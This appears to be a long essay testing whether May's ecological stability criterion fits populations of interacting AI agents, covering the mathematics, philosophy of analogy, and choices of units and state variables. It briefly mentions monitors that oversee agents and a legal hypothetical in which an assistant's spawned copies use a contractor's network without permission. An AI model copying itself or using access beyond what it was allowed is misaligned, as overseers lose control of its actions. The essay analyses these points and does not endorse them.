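# Disanalogies between biological ecosystems and populations of interacting AI systems

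## May's stability result and the populations of AI systems it might describe

A population of AI systems is a set of running AI programs that affect one another's behaviour. Large groups of AI programs already work side by side. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform of the AI company Anthropic. One automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second monitor reviews the activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that builds up gradually across several agents.

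A simpler case is a group of a few thousand agents, all started from the same AI system, that edit one shared body of code and read one another's notes. If one agent writes a mistaken assumption into a shared file, the others may correct it or build on it, and the group eventually either returns to its earlier way of working or moves far from it. Ecologists have long asked whether lakes and forests recover from disturbances, and May's stability result is a well-known mathematical treatment of that question. It is far from clear that the result applies to the agents, since nobody breeds them and their developer can redesign them all at once.

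Here, a model is a trained AI system stored as a set of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run any number of copies, called instances, each with its own context (the text it is working from), memory and tools. The few thousand agents above are all instances of one model.

Before Robert May, most ecologists expected complexity to help a community survive. Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, traces the maxim that "complexity begets stability" back to about 1880. The ecologist Robert MacArthur gave an argument for it in 1955. As the lecture notes *Stability of large ecological communities* summarise it, energy in a food web with many species has many channels from resources to consumers, so if one channel fails, another can take its place. In 1972 May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, published a two-page note, "Will a Large Complex System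 be Stable?", which suggested that complexity could instead make a community less stable. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, describes the note as "something of a polemic", a counterexample to the belief that more interaction must mean more stability.

### From a disturbance to an eigenvalue

A stability analysis tracks how one or more quantities, called state variables, change over time. In ecology the state variable is usually the abundance of a species, such as the number of pike in a lake. For the agents it might be the share of the code that rests on the mistaken assumption, though other choices are possible and the choice matters. An equilibrium is a set of values at which none of the state variables changes. It is locally stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

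If a system has a single state variable, and its distance y from equilibrium changes at a rate a·y, then y grows or shrinks exponentially, as e^(at). If a is −1, y falls to about 37% of its size in each unit of time. If a is +0.5, y keeps growing, at least until it is no longer small.

Two parts that affect each other already show something new:

rate of change of y₁ = −y₁ + b·y₂

rate of change of y₂ = −y₂ + b·y₁

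Each part damps its own disturbance, which contributes −1 to the rate, and pushes the other part in the same direction as that disturbance with strength b. If both parts are disturbed by the same amount in the same direction, each disturbance changes at b − 1 times its current size. If the disturbances are equal and opposite, the rate is −1 − b. When b = 0.5, both rates are negative and every disturbance dies away. When b = 1.5, the first rate is +0.5, so a shared disturbance grows, although either part alone would settle down.

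Those two rates are the eigenvalues of the system. An eigenvalue is the rate at which a disturbance grows or shrinks if it keeps the same shape as it develops, which most disturbances don't. Complex eigenvalues belong to disturbances that oscillate, and only the real part determines whether the oscillations grow. If we reverse the sign of one of the two links above, so that the first part boosts the second while the second suppresses the first, as prey and predator do, the eigenvalues become −1 ± bi. The real part is −1 whatever the value of b, so the oscillations always die out.

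For S parts the procedure is the same with more bookkeeping. The rate of change of part i is some function, possibly a complicated one, of all S state variables. Close to equilibrium a straight line approximates any smooth function well, so for small disturbances

rate of change of yᵢ ≈ Mᵢ₁y₁ + Mᵢ₂y₂ + … + MᵢₛyS.

Mᵢⱼ measures how much a small change in part j alters the rate of change of part i. These values form the S-by-S interaction matrix, which ecologists call the community matrix. The equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part.

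This procedure does not depend on the population being alive. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applies it to agents built on large language models. The state variables are the shares of the population in each possible memory state. The paper starts with all agents in the same memory state, moves a small share of them to other states, and computes the eigenvalues numerically, subject to the constraint that the shares add up to one. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the population returns to agreement at a speed given by the size of that eigenvalue.

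That calculation requires the rules by which agents change state, and nobody has the equivalent for a large ecosystem. The interaction matrix for a community of 150 species has 22,500 entries, and field ecologists have measured very few such entries anywhere.

### May's criterion

May got around the missing measurements by asking what is typical. He took the idea from the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had replaced the unknown details of the uranium nucleus with a large table of random numbers and still recovered many features of the experimental data. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) briefly recount this history.

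A random community has −d in every diagonal position of the table, where d is the strength of self-regulation, the damping that each part exerts on itself. In a species, this damping comes from crowding, because more pike means less food per pike. Every other entry is chosen independently. With probability 1 − C it is zero, meaning that one part has no direct effect on the other. With probability C it is drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. C is the connectance, the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the spread of interaction strengths. Once the table is full, the system it describes is deterministic.

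A theorem called the circular law describes where the eigenvalues of such a table lie. It applies to an S-by-S table of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, with every entry divided by √S. As S grows, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius one, centred on zero in the complex plane.

May's table needs only a change of scale. An off-diagonal entry is zero with probability 1 − C and has mean square σ² with probability C, so its variance is Cσ². That is σ√C times the standard size, and the undone division by √S brings in another factor. The disc therefore has radius

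σ√C × √S = σ√(SC).

The −d on the diagonal shifts every eigenvalue to the left by d. The disc is now centred on −d, and its rightmost point lies at σ√(SC) − d. All real parts are negative when that point lies left of zero, which gives May's criterion:

σ√(SC) < d.

Intuitively, the square root arises because each part receives influences from about SC others, some positive and some negative, and these partly cancel. Their sum grows like √(SC), as the distance from the start of a random walk grows like the square root of the number of steps. Self-regulation stays at d however large the system becomes.

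As an example, let d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, and let the number of parts grow.

| Parts (S) | Average number of links into each part (SC) | σ√(SC) | Rightmost point of the disc | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | stable |
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | −0.05 | stable, slow return |
| 150 | 15 | 1.16 | +0.16 | unstable |
| 400 | 40 | 1.90 | +0.90 | strongly unstable |

The system becomes unstable when S exceeds d²/(σ²C), which is about 111 here. At 100 parts the system still returns to equilibrium, but its slowest disturbances take roughly twenty times as long to fade as a disturbance in an isolated part. At 150 parts the fastest-growing disturbance doubles in just over four units of time.

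Strictly, the formula holds only as the number of parts and the number of links to each become very large; in small systems an eigenvalue can fall outside the disc. May compared his formula with earlier computer experiments by Gardner and Ashby on systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, and even with four variables, the results differed by no more than 30%. However, Feng and Shcherbina point out in *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* that May gave no proof, and that Cohen and Newman later showed that his criterion can fail when the table changes with the number of parts in some way other than a simple rescaling.

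S appears in the criterion only in the product SC, so a larger population need not be closer to instability if connectance falls as it grows. If each of 30,000 instances exchanges influence with ten others and σ = 0.3, the left side is still about 0.95, the same as for 100 parts with ten links each, although the formula is only approximate with so few links per part. May drew a related conclusion for ecology, that a species should interact more weakly the more others it interacts with. He also found that grouping interactions into blocks can make stability more likely. In Gardner and Ashby's set-up, a 12-species community with 15% connectance is almost never stable, but about 35% of communities are stable when the interactions are arranged in three separate blocks of four species, each with 45% connectance.

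### The premises

The criterion rests on six premises, and a population of AI systems might fail any of them.

1. An equilibrium exists. May assumed a resting point and asked only whether the system would return to it. In ecology the resting point must also be feasible, which means that every species has a positive abundance there. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) argues that a check of feasibility should come before any check of stability. In its random model, where interactions weaken as the system grows, May's condition still guarantees that a feasible equilibrium is stable. But large systems in that model never have a feasible one, so the guarantee covers nothing.

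2. The state variables are fixed. The same S quantities describe the system before and after the disturbance. A new fish species in the lake does not count as a disturbance in this sense, since it adds a row and a column to the table.

3. Every part regulates itself. If d is zero, the disc is centred on zero and half of it lies on the unstable side, however weak the interactions. May also gave every part the same d, a simplification that later work relaxes.

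4. Interactions are independent draws with mean zero. The shape of the distribution hardly matters: numbers drawn evenly from an interval give the same disc as numbers from a bell curve. Independence matters a good deal. If the effect of i on j has correlation ρ with the effect of j on i, the disc becomes an ellipse and the criterion becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d. In the worked example a correlation of −0.5, of the kind that predators and prey produce, raises the limit from 111 parts to 444, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 49. Allesina and Tang's *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) works out a mixture of competition and mutual benefit, in which the two effects within a pair share a sign. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1 such a community breaks the criterion at 15 species, where independent draws would allow nearly 40. A mean other than zero can put a single eigenvalue outside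 the disc altogether.

5. The rules do not change. The table stays the same while the disturbance plays out. If interaction strengths shift during that time, the eigenvalues of a snapshot no longer settle the matter, since a system can be stable at every frozen moment and still run away. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* (2026) puts May's question to systems of this kind.

6. Time is continuous. May's parts adjust to one another without pause. If they update in rounds instead, stability requires every eigenvalue of the round-to-round table to have size below one. Let each part correct a fraction d of its own deviation per round. For d up to 1 the criterion comes out unchanged. For d between 1 and 2 the part overshoots, and the limit on σ√(SC) drops from d to 2 − d, so that stronger self-correction now makes the system less stable.

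Even where all six hold, the result is local, meaning that it covers only small disturbances. It does not predict where an unstable system ends up. An unstable lake ecosystem might lose three species and then settle, or its populations might cycle forever.

### The dispute over real ecosystems

Ecologists have argued for fifty years about how much of this applies to nature. Rainforests and coral reefs are complex and they persist, which seems to conflict with a simple reading of the formula. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues ran the most extensive test on food webs in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016). They gathered 116 published food webs from marine, freshwater and land habitats, each with between 6 and 54 groups of species. All the webs came from Ecopath, a modelling framework common in fisheries management that balances the biomass flowing into and out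 of each group. They calculated an interaction matrix for each web from diets, biomasses and consumption rates. They then set the diagonal to zero and measured instability by the real part of the rightmost eigenvalue, which shows how much self-regulation the web would need to be stable.

Instability showed no relation to the number of species, to connectance or to the spread of interaction strengths. Jacquet and colleagues found that richer and more connected webs tended to have weaker interactions, as May's formula would suggest for systems that survive, but the tendency was too slight to explain the result. So they scrambled the webs one feature at a time to see which features mattered. Real webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced that pattern with a normal distribution, May's relation appeared, and complexity accounted for 64% of the variation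 in stability. Removing the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also made the relation appear, but complexity then accounted for only 20% of the variation. Two other features, the concentration of strong interactions low in the food chain and the layout of who eats whom, made webs more stable but did not hide the relation.

This is good evidence against premise 4 for food webs, but weaker evidence about stability in the wild. Ecopath assumes that each web is in balance, so the study assumed premise 1 rather than testing it, and nobody observed these webs recovering from a disturbance. The team also had no data on self-regulation and set the diagonal of each matrix to zero. If more complex webs regulate themselves more strongly, that alone could keep them stable, and this analysis could not detect it. Jacquet and colleagues acknowledged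 this and reran the analysis with self-regulation proportional to each group's biomass. The webs became more stable, and stability was still unrelated to complexity, but the proportional rule was itself an assumption.

Two years earlier, Neutel and Thorne (2014) had reached a similar view in *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles and the absence of a relation*, using better measurements of fewer places. They studied 21 soil food webs and two tundra communities on Signy Island in the maritime Antarctic, with 23 and 18 feeding groups, where earlier fieldwork had recorded the respiration and biomass of each species. For each web, they kept the pattern of who eats whom, replaced the observed interaction strengths with random ones a hundred times, and compared the random versions with the original. They concluded that the supposed conflict between complexity and stability is largely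 an artefact of how theorists choose interaction strengths.

Researchers still disagree about how complexity affects stability. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* cites both the food-web study and a 2022 paper on microbes with the opposite finding, described in its title as a "complexity-stability trade-off". There are also theoretical exceptions to May's result, such as the "anti-May" regime in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024), where adding competitors makes a community more stable.

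*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) is the most recent attempt to reopen the mathematics. Thorne, who co-wrote the Antarctic study, does without random tables and uses a method that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. In 1892 Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving the equations, by finding a single number that measures the size of a disturbance and showing that it always falls. The simplest such number is the sum of the squares of the yᵢ. Thorne splits the interactions into a balanced part, in which one species gains whatever the other loses, and a leftover imbalance. The balanced part adds nothing to the change in this sum, however strong it is, which is why the predator–prey pair with eigenvalues −1 ± bi was stable for every b. Instability can then come only from imbalance that overwhelms the weakest self-regulation in the system.

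The test is conservative. For May's own random tables, with the values of the worked example, it guarantees stability only up to about 55 parts, half of May's limit of 111. Between 55 and 111 parts the system is stable, but some disturbances grow for a while before they fade. Ecologists call this reactivity, and for a group of AI instances working on live systems, the temporary growth could matter as much as the eventual recovery. Thorne also gives a less strict test, which weights species differently, and a third that gives a guaranteed speed of recovery.

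The paper presents no new data, and its abstract overstates the argument by describing it as countering the broad conclusion that began the debate. Lyapunov's condition in its most general form agrees exactly with the eigenvalue test, so it doesn't reclassify any unstable system as stable. Thorne acknowledges this and describes the approach as a complement to May's results. The method can, however, give an answer for one particular table of interactions, with unequal self-regulation and whatever structure it has. May needed random numbers because nobody could measure 22,500 interactions in a lake. The developers of a group of AI instances decide which instances can read which files and can log the traffic, so they may be able to get the particular table more easily.

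## When a difference between two systems defeats an analogy

Before a developer feeds its agents' logged traffic into May's mathematics, someone has to decide whether the mathematics fits them. Two short arguments give opposite answers, and neither works as it stands. The argument for transfer goes:

1. May's theorem covers any large system whose parts affect one another.
2. A population of AI systems is a large system whose parts affect one another.
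3. So the theorem covers populations of AI systems, and they tend to lose stability as they gain members and links.

In *The Limits of the Plannable*, Chadwick (1977) took Gardner and Ashby's simulations, which May had built on, to suggest that all large complex dynamic systems become unstable beyond some level of connectance. He concluded that the same considerations "must apply also" to attempts to plan societies and economies.

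The argument from disanalogy goes:

1. Ecologists apply the theorem to organisms, which breed, come from many separate lineages and have no designer.
2. AI systems do not breed. Developers copy them, give many of them the same origins and redesign them.
3. So the theorem does not cover populations of AI systems.

The argument for transfer is valid, but its first premise is false, because the theorem covers only large systems that meet the six conditions listed earlier. Nobody has checked most large systems against those conditions. If the first premise is corrected to include them, the second premise must be that the agents meet them, for example that the agents have an equilibrium and that their interactions are independent. This requires evidence about the particular agents.

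The premises of the argument from disanalogy are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that the theorem depends on breeding, separate lineages or the lack of a designer. Children learn to add with apples, but addition also works for bricks because it doesn't depend on what is being counted.

### Which differences count

The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote an influential account of analogy in a 1966 book on models and analogies in science. Her terms go back to John Maynard Keynes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). She called the known similarities between two systems the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the better-understood system for which nobody has yet established a counterpart in the other.

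A lake and a group of agents both have many members that affect one another, which is part of the positive analogy. Breeding is part of the negative analogy, because agents don't breed. The neutral analogy still includes whether each agent damps its own deviations, as crowding damps deviations in the number of pike. It also includes the prediction that adding links eventually makes the group unstable.

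Counting the similarities between two systems and weighing them against the differences is not a sound way to judge an analogy. In his encyclopedia article, the philosopher Paul Bartha illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

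Hesse held that an analogy fails once the less-understood system turns out to lack an essential property of the better-understood one. In her example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid, and fluids are conserved. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved. Bartha finds this criterion too strict because it fixes which properties are essential before considering the analogy's purpose. Rectangles and boxes differ in a basic property, their number of dimensions. Still, the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter is a good reason to conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

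Hesse also required the two systems to share observable properties, which would rule out the comparison between lakes and agents because they share little besides equations. She called one analogy that rested on a shared equation alone "useless for prediction". The philosopher John Norton objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that this requirement undervalues the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrostatic force, which rests on both fields obeying the same law apart from a sign. Similarly, the equations for an ideal fluid have the same form as those for twisting a solid, so engineers can use water moving through a system of pipes to predict the stresses in a planned structure.

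In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Bartha proposes that an arguer must first explain how the known similarities are connected to the predicted feature in the better-understood system. There must also be no known difference that would break this connection in the other system. If the connection is a proof, the relevant features are the concepts and assumptions used in the proof. In *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) writes that the key issue is whether the differences "play an essential part" in the connection.

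Norton doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. He thinks a particular fact about the two systems has to justify each inference. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but replies that such a fact is often what an investigator is trying to find out. I don't see how the dispute changes what is needed to apply May's result, since either way someone has to check whether the agents satisfy the assumptions of the proof. If they do, the conclusion follows by deduction, and the comparison with the lake adds no evidence.

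Pike eat perch, whereas agents read one another's files. This seemingly large difference doesn't matter for May's proof, because the proof uses only the numbers in the interaction matrix, and each number gives the size and direction of an effect, not how the effect comes about. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy along these lines, as the same system of relations holding across elements that need not be similar.

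May's formula can fail for agents with a shared origin, because it assumes that positive and negative influences largely cancel. Suppose a hundred agents, all copies of one model, each read notes from ten others and, being copies, all tend to build on a mistake they read instead of correcting it. Every link has strength +0.15, and self-regulation is 1. Putting the typical link size into May's formula gives 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47, which is well below 1 and so predicts a stable group. But if all the agents are slightly wrong in the same direction, each one receives ten influences that add up to 1.5 times the error, against a damping of 1, so the shared error grows at a rate of 0.5.

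If the copies all corrected mistakes instead, with every link at −0.15, the same shared error would fade faster than it would in an isolated agent. So a difference that affects a premise can change the answer in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica, but this difference strengthens the case for life there because cold hinders life.

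### A theorem from cybernetics

Gardner and Ashby's 1970 simulations concerned "cybernetic" systems, a term from the study of control and feedback in both machines and animals, so the mathematics was never specific to organisms. They chose the interaction strengths at random, varied the share of variables that affected one another, and found the sudden loss of stability that Chadwick cites. *Evolutionary constraints on the complexity of genetic regulatory networks* (2018) recounts how May extended this work into his criterion.

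A year before May's note, Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) addressed the same problem in *On the synthesis of general systems*. They extended Ashby's earlier work and found that the probability of stability in linear systems falls exponentially as the number of state variables rises. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists May's assumptions in a chapter section on ecologies, but even there, species enter only through their number, S.

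Size also affects stability in simulations that include no biology. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) reports 100,000 random systems at each size, with connectance at 0.5. About 5% of the systems with 10 parts were unstable, 60% of those with 20 parts and 93% of those with 26. In systems this small, the chance of instability rises gradually with size, so a group of twenty agents would have no sharp size limit to stay under.

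May and two colleagues later applied ideas from ecological networks to finance in "Ecology for Bankers". Whether his stability result holds there also depends on how banks affect one another, not on whether they resemble living things.

### What an observation needs

A theorem holds wherever its premises hold, but we can expect an empirical regularity, such as a pattern ecologists have seen in many lakes, to continue only where the causes that produced it still operate. Often nobody is sure what those causes are.

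May derived from his formula that species with many links should have weak ones, and the ecologist Ramón Margalef had reported from field evidence that such species do tend to have weak links. May's result also applies to agents that meet his premises. If each agent reads four times as many files, the influence of each file has to halve to keep the group equally stable. But giving an agent access to more files doesn't in itself weaken the influence of each file, so the pattern Margalef reported will be absent among agents unless something else weakens it.

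The same distinction partly resolves an old puzzle. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) notes that some call May's criterion a paradox, because ecologists find that biodiversity brings stability in many systems. May's theorem is about random tables, and the food-web studies described earlier suggest that lakes are not random tables, so the theorem and the ecologists' observation can both be true. A developer could still draw conflicting lessons from them. The observation seems to be a reason to add more kinds of agents, while the theorem is a reason not to add parts at a fixed connectance and interaction strength.

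To use the observation, the developer would need to know why diverse communities are stable and whether the same reasons apply to agents. Predator and prey have opposite effects on each other, which help to steady food webs. An agent that reads a file takes nothing from the agent that wrote it, so the difference between eating and reading matters here. A second possible cause of stability is that ecologists can only study communities that have lasted, and these may have long since lost the species that could not live alongside the rest. A developer can start a thousand agents that have not gone through any such sorting.

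### If some of the premises fail

Probably no group of agents satisfies all six premises of May's result exactly, so the theorem doesn't strictly establish its conclusion for any of them. But dismissing the result for that reason would also rule out nearly every use of it in ecology, and most uses of mathematics in engineering. In practice, the result's usefulness depends on how much the answer changes when a premise fails, and that varies a lot.

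Sometimes a difference between two systems barely changes the conclusion. *From Network Structure to Dynamics and Back Again* (2008) discusses two common objections to May's model, that natural networks are not random and that real systems may oscillate or behave chaotically instead of settling at a fixed point. It also describes an analysis that replaced local stability near a fixed point with a global measure of robustness. Robustness still fell as the network gained nodes, links and interaction strength, in quantitative agreement with May's formula.

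Simulations of small random systems give a second case. Letting the parts respond at different speeds lowered the share of unstable systems from 93% to 90% for systems with 26 parts and raised it very slightly for those with 10. On this evidence alone, a developer whose agents work at different speeds would have little reason to dismiss the result.

For the agents that all build on one another's mistakes, the answer reverses. So the sceptic is right that nobody can assume the result survives when a premise fails, but the remedy is to redo the calculation without that premise. Some theorems need much weaker assumptions than May's. *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem* (Patil and Meena, 2026) uses one that doesn't require randomness. Each part of the system has a disc in the complex plane, centred on that part's diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the total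 size of the other parts' influences on it, ignoring their signs. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. The group is therefore locally stable if each agent's self-regulation exceeds the total influence on it, however similar the agents are.

If each agent has self-regulation of 1 and ten incoming links, links no stronger than 0.09 guarantee stability, because they add up to at most 0.9. May's formula would allow links of about 0.3, more than three times as strong, because it assumes that influences are independent and cancel. The bound from the disc test can be very loose. In one unstable network that Patil and Meena computed, the rightmost eigenvalue was about 11 and the bound was about 351. The test still requires an equilibrium and an interaction matrix that stays the same while the disturbance plays out.

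Patil and Meena use one general equation for epidemics, gene regulation, animal populations and chemical reactions. In their networks of 2,000 nodes, the Gershgorin disc of the best-connected node contained the eigenvalue that determined stability. If the same held for a group of AI agents, the agent with the most links would be the first to examine.

### The case against calling technology an ecosystem

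Some critics object to any use of ecological language for technology. Maria Farrell (2022), in *Your platform is not an ecosystem*, argues that the word makes the companies that use it look good, and proposes "plantation" instead. No one is in charge of an ecosystem, which consists of "unbidden organisms" and their surroundings, but an app store has an owner who sets the terms of competition, decides what users can choose from and takes much of the value. Calling it an ecosystem suggests competition and choice where there is little of either, and draws attention away from the burdens on everyone else.

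In *What's in an Ecosystem?*, an essay published by Reboot, Ashwin Ramaswami argues that technologists can learn from ecology, but that the metaphor fails because people designed and wrote everything in the digital world. Those who treat that world as natural may come to see its faults as inevitable.

Much of this does not affect the mathematics, since May's result would apply just as well to a plantation that met its premises. Farrell also relies on ecology throughout her essay. She compares social media to algal blooms fed by fertiliser, and she fondly recalls a 1980s computer simulation of rabbits and foxes that ran on differential equations. Her complaints about monoculture and central control are relevant to two of May's premises, that influences are independent and that the interaction matrix stays fixed, because monoculture can affect the first and an owner who can change the rules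 can affect the second. These are reasons to check whether the premises hold, which is a narrower conclusion than hers.

Ramaswami's point about design is a weaker objection to a stability analysis than it seems. Designing the parts of a system does not determine how they behave together, and nobody writes a model's weights by hand. He also concedes that people have shaped the natural environment for millennia. May's theorem makes no assumption about whether a system was designed, although a designer who intervenes during a disturbance changes the system being analyzed.

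The objection about responsibility is harder, and mathematics can't answer it. A developer decides how many agents to start and which files they can read. If the group then keeps moving further from its earlier way of working, calling this "ecosystem collapse" would be misleading even if May's formula had predicted it, because the name makes the result of the developer's choices sound like a natural disaster.

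## What would play the part of a species

A claim that a system is stable has no content until someone names the system's parts and the quantity to follow in each. In a lake, ecologists can treat each species, such as pike, as a part and follow how many there are, but no term identifies both the parts and the quantity for AI systems. Suppose the developer of the few thousand coding agents announces that the group is stable. If this refers to the number of running agents, it is trivially true, because the developer sets that number. If it refers to the share of the code that rests on a mistaken assumption, it may well be false. If it refers to the agents' weights, it could hardly be false, since nothing the agents do at work changes their weights.

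In May's kind of analysis, each part must have its own number, which can change while the other parts' numbers stay the same, and the part must last at least as long as the disturbance. Together, the numbers must also be enough to predict what happens next. If two groups of agents have identical numbers but reliably develop differently afterward, the interaction matrix is missing a row for something that affects the outcome.

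### Where to draw the line around an AI system

Lawyers face the same problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models and a swarm of small open-weight agents. Months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission, and by then the small agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as one actor, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that goals do not reliably correspond to a model, an instance or a thread, and propose that the law create the unit itself, as a corporation that people own and AIs run. A court needs one answer to penalise the right party, but a stability analysis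 can use different units for different questions.

The instance is the obvious first candidate. Each instance has its own context, so its errors can differ from those of other instances. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the physical instance, a chip running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation on whatever hardware. The virtual instance is more useful here because a mistake stays with the conversation even when the hardware changes. But the matrix gains or loses a row whenever an instance starts or ends.

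A model lasts longer than its instances, but it has no changing state of its own while its weights stay fixed. An analyst would have to track an aggregate over its instances, such as their average error. This loses no information if all the instances respond alike and share the same error. A hundred copies that all built on one another's mistakes would then count as one component with a single growing error, and the influence between copies would become a lack of self-regulation within that component. With only a handful of models, though, S (the number of components) is too small for May's large-system formula, and the analyst would have to calculate the eigenvalues directly.

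Model families (a base model and everything trained from it) and developers' product lines are still larger units, suited to questions about market share over several years. Their members change over that time, and a product line can keep its name while its new model responds quite differently from the old one.

For the coding agents, a model together with its memory and tools is probably the best choice. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) defines its unit as a language model with persistent memory, access to tools, and the ability to act without a prompt, and suggests that the individual may be spread across all of these. Memory matters because an agent can carry a mistake from one session into the next. The simplified mathematical model in *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (2025) therefore includes the documents each system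 can retrieve as part of its state.

The parts don't all have to be AI systems. In Najarro and his co-authors' set-up, the agents also share a pool of tools that they write themselves. A shared file or tool belongs to no single agent, and the simplest way to handle it is to give it its own row and column. Its state could be the fraction of its lines that are wrong, which the agents change and which changes them in turn.

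### Three hard cases

Two agents can run on the same model with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. If one prompt tells an agent to write code quickly and the other tells an agent to look for faults, the first agent may build on an error in a shared file while the second corrects it. Their entries in the matrix then have opposite signs, so they need separate rows even though their weights are identical. *Where is the Mind?* offers one possible way to group such agents, by persona, a region of the model's internal activity that goes with a certain character. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin, who developed this proposal, regard the evidence for it as preliminary. A developer can avoid the question of personas by testing directly whether the two prompts change how the agents respond to one another's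 errors.

A controller with subagents is harder to classify. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count them as one unit when they act as one system. This is convenient, but it can hide an instability. Suppose each of two subagents damps its own deviation at a rate of 1 and reacts against the other's with strength 1.5, so that when one becomes too cautious the other becomes too bold. Their average deviation fades at a rate of 2.5, so the controller's combined output looks steady even while the gap between them grows at a rate of 0.5. If both can write to files that outsiders read, the analyst needs to follow them separately.

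The third case is a fine-tuned descendant, made by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. It is a different model with its own weights, but whether it needs its own row depends on how it responds to its neighbours, not on its ancestry. If it still responds much as the original does, an analyst can group the two with little loss. Light fine-tuning to change its tone may leave those responses intact, while equally light training to distrust other agents' notes could reverse them.

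### Four quantities to follow

After fixing the parts, a modeler still has to choose a state variable, and the choice varies widely in recent work. Crawley and Tanaka follow the number of active AI systems. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) follows opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) uses adjustable parameters, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses error rates.

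| State variable | Equilibrium | Self-regulation | Instability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of running instances | New instances exactly replace lost ones | Growth slows as compute runs short or larger groups attract detection | Numbers run away upwards or fall to zero | Crawley and Tanaka |
| Opinion or other behaviour | No agent changes its view from one round to the next | A pull towards the agent's starting view or the model's default view | A small push carries the group to a different view | Probine and colleagues |
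| Adjustable parameters | Parameters rest at an approved reference point | A pull back towards that point | The models drift away from it together | Nagaraj |
| Error rate | Fresh errors balance the errors that agents drop | An agent's tendency to drop its own errors when it answers again | Errors in one round produce more errors in the next | Jamshidi |

The same group can be stable in one row of this table and unstable in another. For example, a fixed number of agents with fixed weights can still persuade one another of a false belief.

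Even within a row, the choice of equations can determine the answer in advance. In the opinion models that Probine and colleagues fitted, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around it, its own starting opinion, and a default view that depends on the model and topic, with weights that add up to one. A small disturbance doesn't change the starting opinion or the default view, so it can persist only through the surrounding opinions. If those have a combined weight of 0.7, each round shrinks the largest deviation to at most 70% of its size, whatever the network looks like. Versions with fixed influence weights and any pull towards a starting or default view can therefore never be unstable, however the real agents behave.

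There is some evidence about where self-regulation comes from. Probine and colleagues had groups of agents argue over contested topics and scored each post by its similarity to a text in favour and a text against. Models that included the pull towards the default view predicted the group's mean opinion with up to 88% less error. However, some of the agents' stubbornness came from the experiment, because the prompt for each new post reminded the agent of its initial opinion.

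Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found a similar pull in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. Their agents usually reached agreement, and disagreement faded exponentially at a rate closely related to the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's weight matrix. The opinion they settled on depended little on their initial opinions and a good deal on the topic and the model's biases. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), populations that only averaged their opinions turned small, lopsided misreadings of one another's messages into a confidently wrong consensus, while populations anchored to their initial opinions stayed much closer to the correct reference.

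A stable outcome can also be a bad one. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied groups of agents judging whether claims were true. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four claims had only one stable state, with the majority wrong. Groups that began with 75% of agents correct lost that majority in most runs.

Adjustable parameters are a more awkward choice for the part of a species. Nagaraj's equations pull each model's parameters towards zero, and he points out that a generative model with all its weights at zero is "a destroyed one". He therefore interprets the state variable as a much smaller "effective coordinate", such as the parameters of a small add-on that keeps learning during use, or a summary statistic. In his equations, strong enough coupling between models can destabilise the group even though each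 model would settle on its own. The numerical studies simulate the equations, so they don't show that any trained network follows them.

### Error rates in full

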